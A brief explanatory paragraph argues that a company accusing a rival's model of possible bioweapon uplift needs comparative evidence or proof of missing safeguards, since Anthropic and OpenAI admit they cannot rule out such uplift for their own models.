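A company that accuses another developer's model because it can't rule out that the model helps people make biological weapons would have to apply the same test to its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they can't rule this out for theirs, so that alone doesn't set the accused model apart. The company would need evidence that the other model gives more help than comparable ones, or that its developer has left out safeguards that others use.
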